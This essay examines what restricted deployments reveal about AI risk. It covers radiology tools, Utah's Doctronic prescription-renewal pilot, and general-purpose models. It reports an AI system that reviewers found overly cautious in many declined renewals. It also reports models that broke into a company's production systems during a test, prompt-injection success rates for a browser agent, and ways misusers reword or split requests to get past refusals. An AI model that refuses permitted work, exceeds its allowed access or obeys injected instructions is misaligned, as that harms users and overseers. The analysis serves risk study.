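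A silent trial can't show how doctors will react to the output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%.

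The researchers may also be unable to check whether the model was right. If the model marks a scan as suspicious and the doctor, who can't see the mark, sends the patient home, nobody does the biopsy that would confirm or rule out disease. Withholding the model's output can also harm a patient, for instance when the model detects a collapsed lung that the doctor has missed. The researchers should decide beforehand which findings they will disclose to the doctor during the trial.

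### Reporting on normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports on an X-ray only when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and passes all others to a radiologist.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran the program on past X-rays of 1,529 patients in Denmark. Specialists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal.

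| | ChestLink | Ordinary radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays recognised | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Critically abnormal X-rays recognised | 99.8% | 93.5% |

ChestLink would have cleared 130 X-rays by itself, of which 120 were normal and 10 were abnormal. So although it recognised 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, about one in 13 of its unsupervised reports would have been wrong. One of those errors concerned a critical finding. Ordinary reports did worse on both measures, perhaps partly because radiologists leave out findings they consider unimportant.

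The saving in work was small, at 8% of all X-rays. A hospital could automate more by accepting more misses. In a later study of a different program, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues found that the program could clear about a quarter of normal X-rays while recognising 99.9% of abnormal ones, and just over half while recognising 98%. Among the roughly 1,200 abnormal X-rays in that study, this means about one miss in the first case and about 25 in the second.

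Once such a program works alone, no radiologist looks at the X-rays it clears, so the hospital has to pay for random checks to keep gathering evidence. If one unsupervised report in 130 misses a critical finding, a radiologist who rereads 5% of them will find one such miss for every 2,600 reports the program issues. At ten reports a day, the program takes about nine months to issue that many.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

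Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay $4 to renew some prescriptions through an AI system from Doctronic. State and federal law don't allow software to do this, but according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew a clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start or change a treatment. The 191 permitted drugs treat conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression. They include apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, but no controlled substances or injections. Doctors' supervision decreases in three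 phases.

| Phase | Cases | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be consistent with an error rate of 1.2%, and most of those renewals might be for the same few blood-pressure pills. Fortune (2026) reports a stricter version, in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The list sorts drugs into at least nine classes, so if these are the categories, doctors would review at least 2,250 renewals before the AI acted alone in all of them.

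Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the ones the first rejected, which brought the share approved by at least one doctor to 97%. This procedure could only raise the approval rate, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted.

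The doctors also thought the AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The doctors' reviews would then cover only the earlier, more cautious version, so the count of reviewed cases ought to start again.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives later figures, from data the company gave the state. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and both doctors disagreed with the AI on these. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up at least 2.2% of them. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase 1, so its record up to then was of the AI and a doctor working together, like that of a shuttle with an attendant.

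Doctronic reports no adverse events. An early status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* likewise mentions no serious safety incidents, and rates the disagreements between AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. This is weaker evidence than a similar record for automated vehicles, because people notice a crash at once, while a patient who keeps taking an unsuitable drug may fall ill months later and go to another clinic. The agreement only requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes it becomes aware of.

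The reviewing doctors may also miss the same things as the AI, because they judged each case on the information it had gathered. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests to be used safely. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic say public documents don't show that the system has access to laboratory results. If it doesn't, and the doctors see only its file, the doctors and the AI could agree every time and still be wrong.

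The pilot has no measured baseline either. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state compares the AI with ordinary renewals, which doctors often approve after limited individual review. That is the right comparison, and Doctronic could measure it by mixing renewals by human doctors into the cases under review, without telling the reviewers which are which. If reviewers rejected 5% of the human renewals and 3% of the AI's, that would support the AI much more strongly than any agreement rate could.

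The contract lists agreement between doctors and the AI among its benchmarks, but sets no rate that the AI must reach before the next phase. Utah can end the agreement at any time, and it expires after a year unless the state grants the one extension allowed. These are good provisions, but none of them specifies which results would lead the state to stop. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board called for a suspension in April and that officials declined. The officials have since set up a joint working group with the board, and ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the results.

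### Patients and bystanders

Doctronic has to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, and they can ask for a human doctor at any point. The patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. In a county with hardly any doctors, the alternative to a quick prescription renewal may be a gap in treatment, which can be more dangerous than the AI. Someone crossing in front of a driverless shuttle may have neither the choice nor the benefit, so a regulator could reasonably accept a higher individual risk from the renewals than from the shuttle.

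This argument covers only the risks that patients know about. They can't weigh the danger of missing laboratory results if nobody tells them what data the system receives. Nonalgorithmic also reports that the terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, so patients may give up more than they realise. People whose X-rays a program reads are in between, because they may get a faster report but usually don't know or choose who or what reads the image.

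### Gradual release of general-purpose models

A program that renews prescriptions has one task, and a doctor can judge each result, whereas a general-purpose model writes, programs, advises and operates other software for anyone with access. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, nevertheless proposed a form of restricted deployment for these models. The developer tests the model, lets outside researchers test it, releases it on a small scale, and then increases its exposure to the outside world as evidence of safety accumulates. Throughout, the developer watches for unexpected behaviour and designs new tests based on what it finds.

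They warn that if a model is capable enough and poorly aligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, even "a restrictive and scaled-back deployment could pose extreme risk". By "extreme" they mean harm that is very large even relative to the scale of deployment, such as tens of thousands of deaths.

Anthropic's trial of a browser agent followed the gradual approach. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) announced an extension that let the company's model click and type in a user's browser. Anthropic gave it to 1,000 subscribers, blocked it from some kinds of site, including financial services, and had it ask before risky actions such as purchases. The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that the model will follow them as though they came from the user. In Anthropic's tests, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the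 time without the new defences and 11.2% with them.

Anthropic wanted these rates much closer to zero before it widened access. In November 2025 it opened the extension to all subscribers on its most expensive plan, after reporting that attacks on a newer model succeeded about 1% of the time when the attacker could keep trying. It still called 1% a meaningful risk. The figures it published with the expansion came from staged attacks, not from the record of the first 1,000 users.

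Staged attacks were the better guide to the risk, because criminals have little reason to write malicious pages for 1,000 people. A pilot that small could easily end without an attack, and attacks would begin once the service had enough users to be worth attacking. The number of successful attacks can also rise while the success rate falls, if the number of users grows fast enough. If every user met one malicious page a year, 1,000 users would suffer 112 successful attacks at a success rate of 11.2%, while a million users would suffer 10,000 at a rate of 1%.

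In April 2026 Anthropic restricted another model, Claude Mythos Preview, much more tightly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to about a dozen large organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The model found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic didn't plan to release the model generally, and wanted to develop safeguards on a less dangerous one before making models of this strength widely available. The restricted release showed how capable the model was and gave defenders a head start. It could show little about how criminals would use the model, because it was designed to exclude them.

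### Harm that limited exposure does not bound

Restricting exposure to the shuttles worked because each injury was small compared with the total the town would accept. A general-purpose model may cause a few very large harms alongside many small ones. In this invented example, the small harm affects one person and the large one affects 100,000.

| | Small harm | Large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance per user | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
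| Expected number of people harmed, 1,000 users | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected number of people harmed, 10 million users | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that 1,000 users go a year without it | 90% | 99.999% |

The large harm accounts for ten elevenths of the expected total, but a year without incident among 1,000 users provides almost no evidence about its rate. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take 300 million user-years, or 30 years with 10 million users.

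The table also favors restricted release, because it assumes that the chance of a disaster falls in proportion to the number of users. One determined person with access may be enough to cause a disaster, and the people most likely to misuse a model will try hardest to get access. They also adapt to the limits, unlike the rain a shuttle encounters. Someone whom a model refuses to help can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or borrow an approved account. The mix of future requests then differs from the mix in the past record, so the confidence horizon no longer applies.

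If the danger comes from the model's own actions, limiting the number of users may hardly help. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI models that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The models didn't need customers to do this. In such cases, the important limits are on the model's tools, permissions and network connections, and they have to be in place before internal testing starts.

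Open-ended tasks also weaken the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what these models can do only after training them, and sometimes only after release. Many tasks have no agreed right answer to score the model against. A supplier may also update its model without telling the businesses that build on it, so their evidence from the restricted period describes a model they no longer use.

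A developer that runs a model on its own computers can close an account or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't withdraw them, because anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the model. A developer can first release the weights only to selected researchers, but this protects the public only while every recipient keeps them secret.

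The developer therefore has to look for the worst uses before publication. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The altered model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were not public, which contributed to the decision to publish. The test gives a useful lower limit on the danger, but someone with better methods may do more with the same weights ten years later.

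### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers can get more out of a small test than a count of failures. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a harmless answer today might get a harmful one in 10,000 further attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this chance for each test query and use the most dangerous queries to predict what a much larger deployment will bring:

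1. For each query, they estimate p, the probability that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They call it the elicitation probability.
2. They convert it to L = −ln p, which is smaller for more dangerous queries.
3. They rank the queries. Let L(n) be the value for a query so dangerous that only one query in n is as bad or worse.
4. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that for large n the logarithm of L(n) falls in a straight line as the logarithm of n rises. They fit this line to the ten most dangerous queries and extend it.

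Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies L by the same factor, which is three quarters in this invented example. The developer measures the top two rows and forecasts the others.

| One query in | L | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

A developer who sent 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly get no harmful answers. But someone who found the worst of 100,000 queries and sent it 1,000 times would have a 69% chance of getting a harmful answer.

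Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. Jones and colleagues' method also worked fairly well for power-seeking choices in multiple-choice questions, though a model may act differently when it has real tools.

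Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will probably appear after release, but too rough to show that the risk is within a tight budget. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while public AI services answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source and assumed that attackers don't adapt. Neither condition holds when a release moves from trusted partners to the public.

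Estimating p can itself take many answers. If a query gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have only a 5% chance of producing one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, can estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 answers. Researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers often, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it.

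The shortcut depends on the altered model producing the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the original sometimes gives dangerous advice in Chinese and the altered one does so only in English, the estimate will be too low. Xun and colleagues tested how well such methods reproduce rare behaviour, using a billion answers from a small model to establish what its rare answers looked like. No method both used little compute and reproduced those answers faithfully. The behaviours they tested were simple, such as swearing or using a Chinese character, and they expect the methods to do worse on harder ones.

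### Where gradual release still helps

Most problems with a general-purpose model aren't catastrophes. A mistake that affects one conversation in 10,000 will probably turn up within a day or two even in a small release, and the developer can correct it before millions of people encounter it. Users also find uses that no tester thought of. As long as the model stays on the developer's computers, a staged start has little downside beyond the delay, which can itself be useful, as it was for the organisations repairing their software.

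Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecast during deployment, on the queries that real users send. The forecast would use the most dangerous queries so far to estimate how much longer the service could continue at low risk. This would be a kind of confidence horizon for language models. Because it draws on live queries, it would detect at least some changes in how people use the model. It would have to run before each expansion, with a limit set in advance.

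Before giving anyone outside access, the developer needs separate evidence about harms that a single use could cause. This evidence could show that the model lacks the necessary ability even after hostile retraining, or that the safeguards hold against skilled attackers who have time to adapt. A developer with good evidence about everyday mistakes and little about catastrophic ones could let the number of users grow while keeping the riskiest tools switched off. That works only if the model can't do serious damage without those tools.
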